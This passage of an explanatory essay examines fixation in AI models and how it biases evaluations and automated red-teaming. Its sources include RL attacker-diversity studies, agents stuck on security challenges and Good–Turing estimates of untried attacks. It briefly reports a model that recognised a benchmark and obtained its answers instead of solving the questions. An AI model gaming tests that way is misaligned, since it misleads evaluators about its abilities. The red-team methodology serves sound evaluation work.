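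Looking for a counterexample by trial and error was also hopeless. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao points out that the determinant of a map like this could have had about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. The three polynomials have at most 360 coefficients in total to adjust.

Tao then partly explains the example. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same product. With suitable restrictions, this multiplication becomes a polynomial map on three-dimensional space with a constant determinant. Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why this last step works.

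Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, showed that the example can also be found with elementary algebra. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its components can be a product of simpler polynomials. But w in Alpöge's map is x(2 − 3xy − x²z). In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), van den Essen therefore started with a similar product, x(1 + xy + x²z), and looked for two other components that would make the determinant constant. By making the simplest choice at each step, he arrived at essentially the same map. He had also thought of starting from an even simpler product, x(1 + xy), which he assumed was "too much to hope for" but which turned out to work as well.

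The example may still have been hard to find. Van den Essen knew that a counterexample existed and that one of its components was a product, so he knew where to start.

#### An unexpected answer from an unknown process

Abhishek Saha called this probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role until then, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). Andrew Blumberg was less impressed and said it mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials". In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that anyone can check the answer, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

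In September, van den Essen wrote that it was still unclear how Alpöge had found the example. This also limits what we can learn from the case about fixation. Claude may have seen the problem in a new way, as Tao did afterwards, or it may have carried out a long and well-directed search, and we don't know how much Alpöge guided it. The unit distance proof is therefore better evidence of reframing.

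Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) argued that AI's mathematical results up to then were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques, and that models had not yet developed substantial new theories. It described the unit distance proof as a new use of known techniques, and suggested that Claude found the Jacobian example by combining learned intuition with extensive search.

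### Why successes don't give a rate of fixation

Famous successes don't show how often models fail. Wood notes that the unit distance proof gives no indication of how many times a model has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI found the proof while testing a model on a collection of Erdős's problems, but didn't say in its announcement how many problems the collection had. It later reran its models on the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power, but a success rate on that problem isn't representative because OpenAI chose the problem after a model had already solved it.

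A larger release allows a rough estimate of how often a model makes progress on the problems it is given. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made reported progress on about 9%.

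The other 91% can't be read as a rate of fixation, because some of those problems may be far too hard for any current method, and in others the model may have chosen the right approach and made a mistake. Calling a failure fixation requires knowing that a workable approach existed and that the model could have carried it out. For an unsolved problem, usually nobody knows either. The 372 successes don't give a rate of reframing, since some may have needed only standard methods. A count of unexpected approaches would also have to exclude cases like the one in which a model recognised a benchmark and obtained its answers instead of solving the questions.

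Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be "Look for a counterexample". Testers could use such hints to learn more about why a model failed a problem that somebody has since solved. They could give the model a useful hint in one attempt and an equally short but unhelpful one in another. If the model solved the problem only with the useful hint, it probably had the ability but had missed the approach.

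Even encouragement that names no method may matter. In the summer of 2026, Claude found a new result while attempting the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The user mostly sent messages such as "keep going", which Anthropic thinks helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. Without a comparison run, we can't tell whether Claude would have found the result without the encouragement.

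A single well-documented case is enough to show that models sometimes reframe a problem, but case reports can't show how often models fail to do so when they need to.

### Measuring how new the solutions are

Controlled experiments avoid part of this problem because they can count every attempt. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measured the variety of a model's ideas. At each step of a solution, they sampled ten possible continuations, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy:

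H = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

P(c) is the share of the probability that belongs to group c. H is zero if all ten continuations express one idea, and about 0.69 if two ideas are equally likely. Some of the tasks required unusual uses of everyday objects, much like Duncker's candle problem. Variety didn't rise steadily with a model's size or release date, though most of the models in that comparison were old. H doesn't show whether an idea is new, since a model could consider several conventional ones.

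In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared agents' solutions with people's solutions to ten past competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate prediction programs. They collected between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions for each competition. A program found the human solutions most similar to the agent's, and GPT-5 then rated how different the agent's approach was from them, from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). The table gives the average ratings.

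| Who produced the solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Bronze-medal solutions by people | 0.29 |
| Silver-medal solutions by people | 0.52 |
| Gold-medal solutions by people | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, in two agent systems | 0.80 and 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

These averages don't show what share of the solutions were new. GPT-5's 1.42 could come from many slightly unusual solutions or from a few radical ones among routine work. For the last row, Bhushan and colleagues rated solutions written for the wrong competition, a check which shows that a useless solution can score as highly novel. The comparison with people also favors the agents, because the medal-level human solutions were written after the competitions had ended, when their creators could see what had worked and had good reason to copy it.

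Despite the novelty of the agents' approaches, only 21% of GPT-5's runs reached medal level, as did 11% of Qwen3-32B's runs in the same agent system. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents.

The agents also got stuck on unusual approaches. In a competition to identify diseases in photographs of cassava leaves, GPT-5 reached the top novelty rating in its fourth attempt. It then kept refining that approach, but its accuracy stayed the same for six attempts in a row. Across all the competitions, Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 attempts that were highly novel but performed poorly. After 87% of them, the agent refined its approach instead of abandoning it, typically with no improvement.

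This looks like a session habit, but the software around the model may be partly responsible. The system that ran GPT-5 always continued from the highest-scoring solution so far, which discourages a change of direction. That rule can't be the whole explanation, because three other search strategies, tested with Qwen3-32B, also settled into small refinements within a few attempts. Bhushan and colleagues didn't compare the stalled runs with fresh starts given the same remaining time, a comparison that would show whether the agents' earlier work was holding them back.

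## Why models might fixate, and whether scale or reasoning helps

Language models tend to repeat text that is already in their context, and an agent's context includes its own earlier attempts. This could lead an agent to form a habit during a session and keep refining a stalled approach. A habit learned in training must have another cause, such as frequent patterns in the training data or reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. All three causes could affect the same model.

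### Copying from the context

When an agent's tool call fails, the surrounding software normally adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how likely six models were to write a particular wrong call before and after this record appeared. The models were tiny by current standards, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

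The failed call's average share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 6% to 54%. To find out whether the models had misunderstood the error, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the call. This still produced 83% of the effect, so the call's presence mattered far more than the message. More detailed error messages and an instruction not to repeat failed calls each made almost no difference. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

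Deleting the failed attempt and trying again produced more exact repeats than leaving it in the context. Deletion restores the original context, in which a model that always writes its most likely call will make the same call again. A retry needs some randomness or new information to differ from the first attempt.

The figures probably overstate how often agents get stuck. Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, so the models were reacting to mistakes they would rarely have made themselves. When each model wrote its most likely next call, it repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, but nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B never repeated the failed call exactly.

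Copying from context fits the earlier experiments in which agents reused outdated tool calls, and also reused a careful check when their history contained one. It can't explain why a model gives the familiar answer to an altered riddle in a fresh context, where there is no earlier answer to copy.

### Frequent patterns in training data

Fascendini and colleagues found that the more closely a model recalled a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version. This is the best evidence from riddles that training data matters. Games allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change the words while keeping the incentives the same.

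*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) had four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt told each model to maximise its own payoff and answer with one word. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

| Model | Named game | No name, actions still called Cooperate and Defect | No name, actions called Circle and Square |
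|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 51 | 72 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 100 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 47 |

Constant cooperation isn't necessarily a mistake, since two players who always cooperate earn 3 points each per round, against 1 point each if both always defect. But the larger models no longer cooperated consistently when the action names changed but the incentives didn't, so they can't have based their choice on the payoffs alone. The small model's results varied a lot between runs, but its near-constant defection also disappeared without the game's name, so it had apparently recognised the game rather than worked out what to do.

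#### Looking inside the models

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens, which estimates what a model would answer if it stopped after a given layer. In Llama-3-8B, defection was the more likely answer through the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end and fell to 39% in the last layer. In Llama-3-70B, it also rose late but was still 82% in the last layer.

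The version of Llama-3-8B not yet trained to follow instructions also showed the rise, but not the fall at the end. The tendency to cooperate therefore came from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that it reflects the cooperative tone of most human writing, but they did not test this.

They also found a direction in Llama-3-8B's internal activity that controls the choice. They could move the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0% to about 93% by setting the direction's strength at one position in one layer. This is causal evidence, unlike the correlation between recalling riddles and failing the altered ones.

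However, they ran these interventions only on Llama-3-8B, the one model that didn't cooperate constantly in the named game. When they repeated the search for the direction on new prompts, they consistently found a different one that had little effect. Removing the game's name also changed this model's behaviour without changing its layer-by-layer pattern, so the pattern can't fully explain the behaviour.

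Their comparison between models has a more serious problem. They report that the final-layer figures match how much each model cooperates when it reasons step by step, and they count Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative because its distance from equilibrium was 0.00. But on their scale, 0 means that both players always defect and 2 means that both always cooperate. Llama-3-70B, which had the highest final-layer figure for cooperation, therefore cooperated least, so the figures do not match the models' behavior.

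Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that models fail to play the equilibrium because a circuit triggered by words suppresses it, not because of "missing competence". Their own results from 48 random games with neutral labels make this doubtful. Nothing in those games should have triggered the circuit, yet the best model came close to an equilibrium in only 42% of them and Llama-3-70B in none. The experiments show that familiar words can determine a model's choice, but not that the model would choose well without them.

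### Reinforcement learning and fewer solution paths

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This could narrow the model to a few reliable methods.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model (before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Training raises its success rate to 50% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average success on a single attempt rises from 2% to 25%. But with 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only the first.

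Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the gap, because when they read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems it rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Making the trained model's answers more random didn't close the gap.

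#### How much does training narrow a model?

Later work has partly confirmed the result. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with its trained version on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution, but the trained model's next token was used wherever the two models ranked different tokens first, which was about 4% of the time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

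| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 16 | 31 | 39 | 42 |
| 128 | 53 | 57 | 61 |
| 256 | 62 | 61 | 68 |

In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, and the trained model only 3.2. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0, so the similarity of openings is a poor measure of how many approaches a model can still take. The hybrid kept nearly all of the gain on single attempts and solved more problems than the trained model when each had 256 attempts. Better accuracy therefore doesn't require losing as much variety as the trained model did.

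Training doesn't always cause narrowing. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on school mathematics. The share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble adding methods. In a common version of the technique, the training signal for attempt i is

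Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, r̄ is the average over all attempts at the problem, and σ is their standard deviation. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) If two of eight attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.7 and each failure −0.6. If all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore strengthens methods that already work some of the time.

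When Cai and colleagues first taught their models from a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of the models' ability, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

#### Training that discovers shortcuts

Reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model to simplify strings of symbols by applying one rule at a time. They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its output limit. These problems resemble extinction problems.

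Training rewarded the model only for correctly formatted solutions that ended in the right symbol. Afterward, the model combined several steps into one and solved problems at the two hardest levels, where the original model had failed in all 1,024 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step, and most of these shortcuts were valid. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also learned valid shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits and correctly applied one that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

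The experiment shows that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the training requires. If the long method had fitted within the limit, the model would have been less likely to abandon it. But the small model needed thousands of rounds of training before it mainly used shortcuts, so the experiment doesn't show that a model will spot a shortcut in a single new problem.

None of these experiments used matched pairs of problems that differ in one detail, so the link to fixation is still a guess. A model might try the familiar solution first every time even if it has many others available, and one with fewer solution paths might still drop the familiar one when a problem rules it out.

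### Is fixation rational inference?

One could defend the models by arguing that most questions that look like riddles do contain a trick, so expecting one is sensible. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes it possible to test this defence:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

Suppose 95% of riddle-like questions contain a trick. The prior odds, meaning the odds before reading the details, are 19 to 1 in favour of a trick. The wording must favour the literal reading by more than 19 to 1 to make that reading the more likely one. If it favours the literal reading by only 5 to 1, the odds are still 19 to 5 in favour of a trick, or about 79%. A solver who looks for a trick in such a case will sometimes be wrong, but less often than one who reads the question literally.

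In one version of the altered cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Monday. This version lacks the apparent contradiction that a trick riddle needs. Suppose that the days add up in half of literal questions of this type but in only one in a thousand trick questions. The wording then favours the literal reading by 500 to 1. Even if the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of a trick, the literal reading is about 26 times as likely, with a probability of 96%. The trick answer would be the better bet only if more than 99.8% of questions of this type contained a trick. These numbers are invented, but they show that a strong expectation of a trick isn't enough to justify the trick answer.

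Following the prior is sensible when the text leaves real doubt. If symptoms fit two diseases equally well, a doctor should lean towards the more common one. If a famous puzzle might contain a typo, a good answer could mention both readings.

Assuming that the user meant the familiar puzzle is unreasonable when the text rules that out. In Jang and colleagues' problems, a missing word could conceivably be an accident, but nobody accidentally writes that a puzzle is not the Tower of Hanoi. An instruction to take the problem as written also makes the user's probable intention irrelevant, and most of the errors persisted despite that instruction. Those errors are mistakes even if the model had good reason to expect the familiar puzzle at first.

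The link between recall and failure is harder to interpret. A general expectation of tricks should affect all riddles about equally, but models did worse on altered versions of the riddles they remembered best. But a rational solver might suspect a misquotation more strongly when the original is famous. A tester could separate these explanations by telling the model that half of the questions contain no trick. The prior odds would then be 1 to 1, and wording that favours the literal reading by 5 to 1 would make that reading 83% likely. A model that understood this and still looked for tricks as often as before would not be following the prior.

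### Do larger models fixate less?

Evidence conflicts on whether larger models fixate less. In Gumaan's experiment, the smallest SmolLM2 model assigned 88% of the probability to the failed call, while the largest, with about thirteen times as many parameters, assigned it 48%. In the named prisoner's dilemma, however, the three larger models cooperated every time and the small one defected almost every time. Recognising a famous game seems to have made all four models repeat a single action, and size may have affected only which action they chose.

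Chen and colleagues report no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness in medical diagnosis, but they also conclude that scaling makes the Einstellung effect worse. That conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of correlation. They also compare models from different companies, trained with different methods, so a difference between two models may have nothing to do with size.

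Stronger models seem to benefit more from some prompts. In the scheduling experiment with changing tools, the rule for switching helped the two stronger models far more than the two weaker ones, though this is mostly evidence that stronger models follow instructions better. Gumaan's tiny models did not follow a much simpler instruction.

### Why studies of reasoning disagree

Studies of reasoning reach opposite conclusions partly because they mean different things by it.

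| Study | What "reasoning" meant | Task | Result with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Extended reasoning switched on, or a separate reasoning model | Altered mathematics problems and puzzles | Usually more rigid |
| Bin Tareaf | A model trained on another model's written reasoning | Ultimatum game with changed payoffs | The only model with the correct threshold |
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | A prompt to think step by step | Named prisoner's dilemma | Much less constant cooperation |
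| Shidara | Recent reasoning models | Medical questions with a misleading cue | Matched physicians |

The riddle experiment can't settle the matter, since its models reportedly used no extended reasoning.

R1-Distill, the model that succeeded in Bin Tareaf's study, was trained by distillation, meaning that it learned from a stronger model's written solutions. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, increased the range of problems a model could solve. R1-Distill's success therefore doesn't contradict the idea that reinforcement learning narrows that range.

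The tasks also differ in how much reasoning they need. To set the right threshold in the ultimatum game, a player has to compare each offer with the payment for rejecting it, and a model that answers immediately has little chance to do this. In many of the altered puzzles, the right answer is obvious from the text, and further reasoning gives the model more chances to explain the change away. That would account for Jang and colleagues' finding that cutting the reasoning short improved accuracy on altered problems and reduced it on the originals.

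In the prisoner's dilemma, step-by-step reasoning may have worked partly because the prompt stated that the equilibrium was for both players to defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed this hint only in games where the models answered directly, so models that reasoned step by step might simply have followed it.

The measured gap between a reasoning model and an ordinary one also depends on which attempts are counted. Jang and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the altered AIME problems. The reasoning model was apparently better at noticing the changed condition but worse at acting on it. It read the condition correctly in 82% of attempts, against 76% for the ordinary model, but answered 49% of those attempts correctly, against 59%. Across all attempts, the reasoning model scored 42% and the ordinary model 46%, a difference well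 within the margins of error.

The age of the models may explain some of the remaining conflict, since Shidara tested newer ones than Jang and colleagues did. Most likely, reasoning helps when a model has to calculate something and can hurt when its first reading was already correct. Testing this would require giving both kinds of task to the same current model with reasoning on and off.

### Parallels with human memory and attention

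The best-supported parallels between people and agents are in their behaviour. Both were less likely to succeed after more practice with an outdated method, and in both, remembering an old solution can get in the way of finding a new one. Sovansky and Ohlsson's water-jar program suggests that memory for steps explains part of this effect in people.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compare their model's combined steps to chunking, the way chess experts learn to treat a group of pieces as one unit. The comparison is a reasonable description, because both turn several familiar parts into one, but the researchers didn't test whether the underlying processes are alike.

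The parallel with human attention is only an analogy. In a language model, "attention" is a calculation that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos switched off the five attention components in Llama-3-8B that responded most to the opponent's past moves, the probability of cooperation changed by only about 4 percentage points.

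## How fixation would bias red-team results

Suppose an attacker model knows many approaches, only one of them works against the target, and the attacker picks that one 2% of the time. It always succeeds with the workable approach and never abandons its first choice within a context. If testers let it try 100 times in one context, it chooses only once, so it succeeds 2% of the time. If they give it n fresh starts, it chooses n times, and its chance of at least one success is

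1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

Ten attempts that each start in a fresh context have an 18% chance of finding the weakness, and a hundred have an 87% chance. With the same attacker and target, a hundred attempts in a single context have a 2% chance.

Real attackers won't meet all of these assumptions. The table gives the percentage chance of success after changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | 100 attempts in one context | 100 fresh starts |
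|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 87 |
| The attacker chooses again after 10% of its failures | 20 | 87 |
| The attacker chooses again after every failure | 87 | 87 |
| The workable approach succeeds in only half of attempts | 2 | 63 |
| The workable approach needs 20 attempts in the same context | 2 | 0 |
| The attacker picks the workable approach 4% of the time on half of the targets and never on the rest | 2 | 49 |
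| The attacker never picks the workable approach | 0 | 0 |

Reconsidering even occasionally helps a lot. An attacker that reconsiders after one failure in ten makes about 11 choices in 100 attempts, so it does about as well as one with 11 fresh starts.

Fresh starts fail completely if they come before an approach has had enough attempts to work. If an approach needs 20 attempts, the best split of 100 attempts is five starts of 20, which succeeds about 10% of the time. Testers rarely know in advance how many attempts a target requires, so they usually can't choose the best split.

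The last two rows concern trained-in habits. A fresh start removes a session habit, but it helps with a trained-in habit only if the attacker's choice is partly random. An average of 2% can include targets on which the attacker never picks the right approach, and no number of retries will help with those targets.

### Estimating the approaches not yet seen

Testers can use the attacker's own record to estimate how often it would still produce something new. If f₁ approaches appear exactly once in n independent runs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new approach is

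f₁ / n

Turing's estimator estimates the probability that the next run will produce a new approach by dividing the number of approaches seen exactly once by the number of runs. With 8 such approaches in 200 runs, the estimate is 8/200, or 4%. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

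We can see why it works if we set aside one of the 200 runs and check whether its approach appears in the other 199. It doesn't if the approach appeared only once in all 200. That is true of 8 runs, so 4% of runs show an approach that no other run does.

The estimate is accurate on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a proof that it is too high by at most 1/n on average, here half a percentage point. The same work gives a limit on the error in any one sample. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

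1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 200 runs and 95% confidence, this is 36 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 10,000 runs. But the formula covers the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. A count of about 8 typically varies by about 3 from sample to sample, which is 1.5 percentage points with 200 runs.

#### Why a search can look complete

The bigger problem is that the estimate describes the attacker, not the target. Suppose ten approaches work against a target, but the attacker only ever uses three of them, equally often. After 200 runs, each of the three has appeared about 67 times. No approach has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. That is correct for this attacker, which will never show anything new. But seven workable approaches remain, and a different attacker might use one of them in its first run.

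Testers make an even simpler mistake when they count retries within one context as separate runs. If a fixated attacker makes one choice and repeats it 200 times, they will again get an estimate of zero from 200 runs, although the formula requires independent runs and they have only one.

Software testers already use the estimate in a similar way. *STADS* (2018) applies it to programs that generate test inputs automatically. It treats the chance of new behaviour as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a new vulnerability. This is sensible because new behaviour is often harmless, just as a new attack often fails. However, the limit holds only while the same program generates the inputs.

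An approach that was tried once and failed isn't well tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to conditions that have appeared too few times to judge reliably, as well as those that have never appeared. Red teamers could do the same by setting a minimum number of attempts for each approach.

### Errors in both directions

Fixation can hide a target's weaknesses or a model's abilities. It can also make a model look more capable than it is when the test problems resemble ones with published solutions. Suppose a model solves 90% of familiar tasks and 20% of tasks that need a new approach. On a test with 40 familiar tasks and 10 that need a new approach, it scores 76%. If half the tasks in real use need a new approach, it will solve only 55% of them overall.

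Leaked answers exaggerate capability for a different reason. A model that already has the answer doesn't need a method for finding it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) argues that security tests must isolate their networks or track where each solution came from, to separate legitimate solutions from contaminated ones.

#### Comparing versions of a model

Fixation may affect one version of a model more than another, which would bias a comparison between them. Suppose an old model never switches approach within a context, while its successor switches after 10% of its failures. Both otherwise match the attacker in the opening calculation. If each test consists of 100 attempts in one context, the old model succeeds in 2% of tests and the new one in 20%. If each attempt starts in a fresh context instead, both succeed in 87% of tests. Testers could therefore report a tenfold improvement or none, depending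 on the procedure.

Both results would be true. The new model is better at recovering from a bad start, which matters if users give it one long session. But a patient attacker who can restart the old model as often as needed gains nothing from the upgrade.

#### Defences tuned to known attacks

A target can also seem to improve because developers have trained it against the approach the attacker uses most. Suppose an attacker uses approach A in 95% of runs and approach B in 5%, and both always work against the old version of the target. If the new version resists A but not B, the attacker's success rate falls from 100% to 5%. The success rate of an attacker that uses A and B equally often would fall only to 50%.

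Both percentages depend on more than the target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can help prepare for quantitative evaluation. A fall in one attacker's success rate is useful evidence that a particular repair works, but weak evidence about attacks that attacker rarely tries.

### How varied are automated attacks?

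Training an attacker to succeed can narrow its attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defending model against each other in three separate runs. Reinforcement learning rewarded the attacker only for success. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated

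retained variety = average distance between attacks after training / average distance before training

A value of 1 means training left variety unchanged. At the final check, the three runs scored between 0.61 and 0.63, so the attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their variety. Their first-attempt success rate against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

The trained attackers also wrote longer messages, and longer messages tend to be more alike on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%, and the margins of error now included losses of less than a quarter. Most of the remaining attacks weren't near-copies of one another either.

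Changes in the kinds of attack are easier to interpret. Software sorted the successful attacks into seven broad families. One family's share rose from 14% early in training to 63% at the end, while the family that had been most common fell from 53% to 16%. Nobody checked the labels by hand. The final shares also varied between runs, with the growing family accounting for 79% of successes in one and only 32% in another.

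This isn't necessarily fixation, because the attacks still worked and nothing in the reward favoured variety. In Luchins's terms, the attackers faced something closer to a critical problem than an extinction problem. Tava's concern is that the defender sees a narrower range of failures and so learns to resist a narrower range of attacks. The experiment doesn't test how the attackers would respond if the attack family they used most stopped working altogether. It also has no comparison run in which the defender stayed fixed, so it can't show whether training the two together caused the loss of variety.

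#### The difficulty of counting approaches

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran several older or smaller models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server. Of the three models run with the same sampling settings, GPT-4o-mini produced 98 distinct strategies, Qwen2.5-Coder 69 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 48.

If 98 strategies appear in 100 runs, at least 96 of them appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next run uses a new strategy is at least 96%. The server had only three vulnerable services, so this high estimate may reflect how strategies were counted rather than how much of the search remains. Almost every run can count as new if small differences in the order of steps define a new strategy, and almost none can if the labels are very broad. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language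 Models* (2026) similarly points out that, for text, counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the estimate.

GPT-4o-mini attacked the same one of the three services first in 82% of runs and Qwen2.5-Coder did so in 63%, while Gemini usually started with a different one. Gemini also fully exploited the server in 85 runs, compared with 56 for GPT-4o-mini, though variety didn't guarantee success. The software around the models prompted them to move on when they repeated themselves, so these figures probably understate how long they would have stayed stuck on their own.

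Human testers can also overlook whole types of attack and be inconsistent, as *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns. The review recommends combining manual testing with automated tools, but this improves coverage only if people and models miss different attacks.

### Agents stuck in long security tasks

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a security investigation in which an agent persisted in the wrong place. The agent started with three locations that an initial search of a server had found. It made about 500 tool calls over an hour, trying one sophisticated attack after another on those locations, and found nothing. A human investigator then searched the server again with a much longer list of possible locations and found the weakness in about five minutes.

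The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agent. The investigator had watched it fail and so already knew that the three locations were probably a dead end. The investigator also used a search list nearly six times as long as the one that produced the agent's starting information. Running a fresh agent without the partial results would have shown whether the starting information caused the problem, but Wiz Research and Irregular don't report doing this.

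They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten challenges based on real vulnerabilities. All three models solved the same nine, and all three failed the tenth in every run. That challenge required looking at a public source outside the target, but the models kept attacking the target directly. This looks like fixation shared by models from three companies, but they all worked within the same software, and nobody checked whether they could have finished the challenge after a hint about where to look. In three of the solved challenges, models succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs, so testers who ran a model once could easily have recorded a false failure.

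More recently, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that frontier systems could complete a fair share of realistic attacks but often missed hidden parts of the target, and that their results varied between repeated runs.

#### Repeating answers known to be wrong

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 very large inference budgets and up to 999 submissions per run. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct. A run ended early if a judging model found at least three submissions in a row with the same meaning.

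Most runs that never reached a correct answer despite this feedback ended in repetition. The table gives this share and the success rates for one long run and for ten shorter runs under the same total token limit, all as percentages. The success rates are averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Unsolved runs ending in repeated answers | Success with one long run | Success with ten shorter runs |
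|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 86 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 92 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 99 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 61 | 65.7 | 72.0 |

A model may repeat an answer after learning that it is wrong because it is fixated or because it has no other ideas. The last two columns help distinguish these explanations. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly every unsolved run ended in repetition, yet ten shorter runs added only about 3 percentage points. The models were therefore mostly unable to solve the remaining tasks, or made the same poor choice each time.

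On Humanity's Last Exam, ten shorter runs added 19 points, as one would expect if session habits were holding the models back. Some of the gain may have simpler causes. The ten runs could use more tokens in total, because long runs that ended in repetition left some unused, and they gave the models ten separate chances to guess.

Newer models gained less from separate runs on all five benchmarks in the comparison. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although that test had only 12 problems. A test with a single long run could therefore exaggerate the progress from an older model to a newer one, as in the invented comparison of two versions.

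### Useful information that agents ignore

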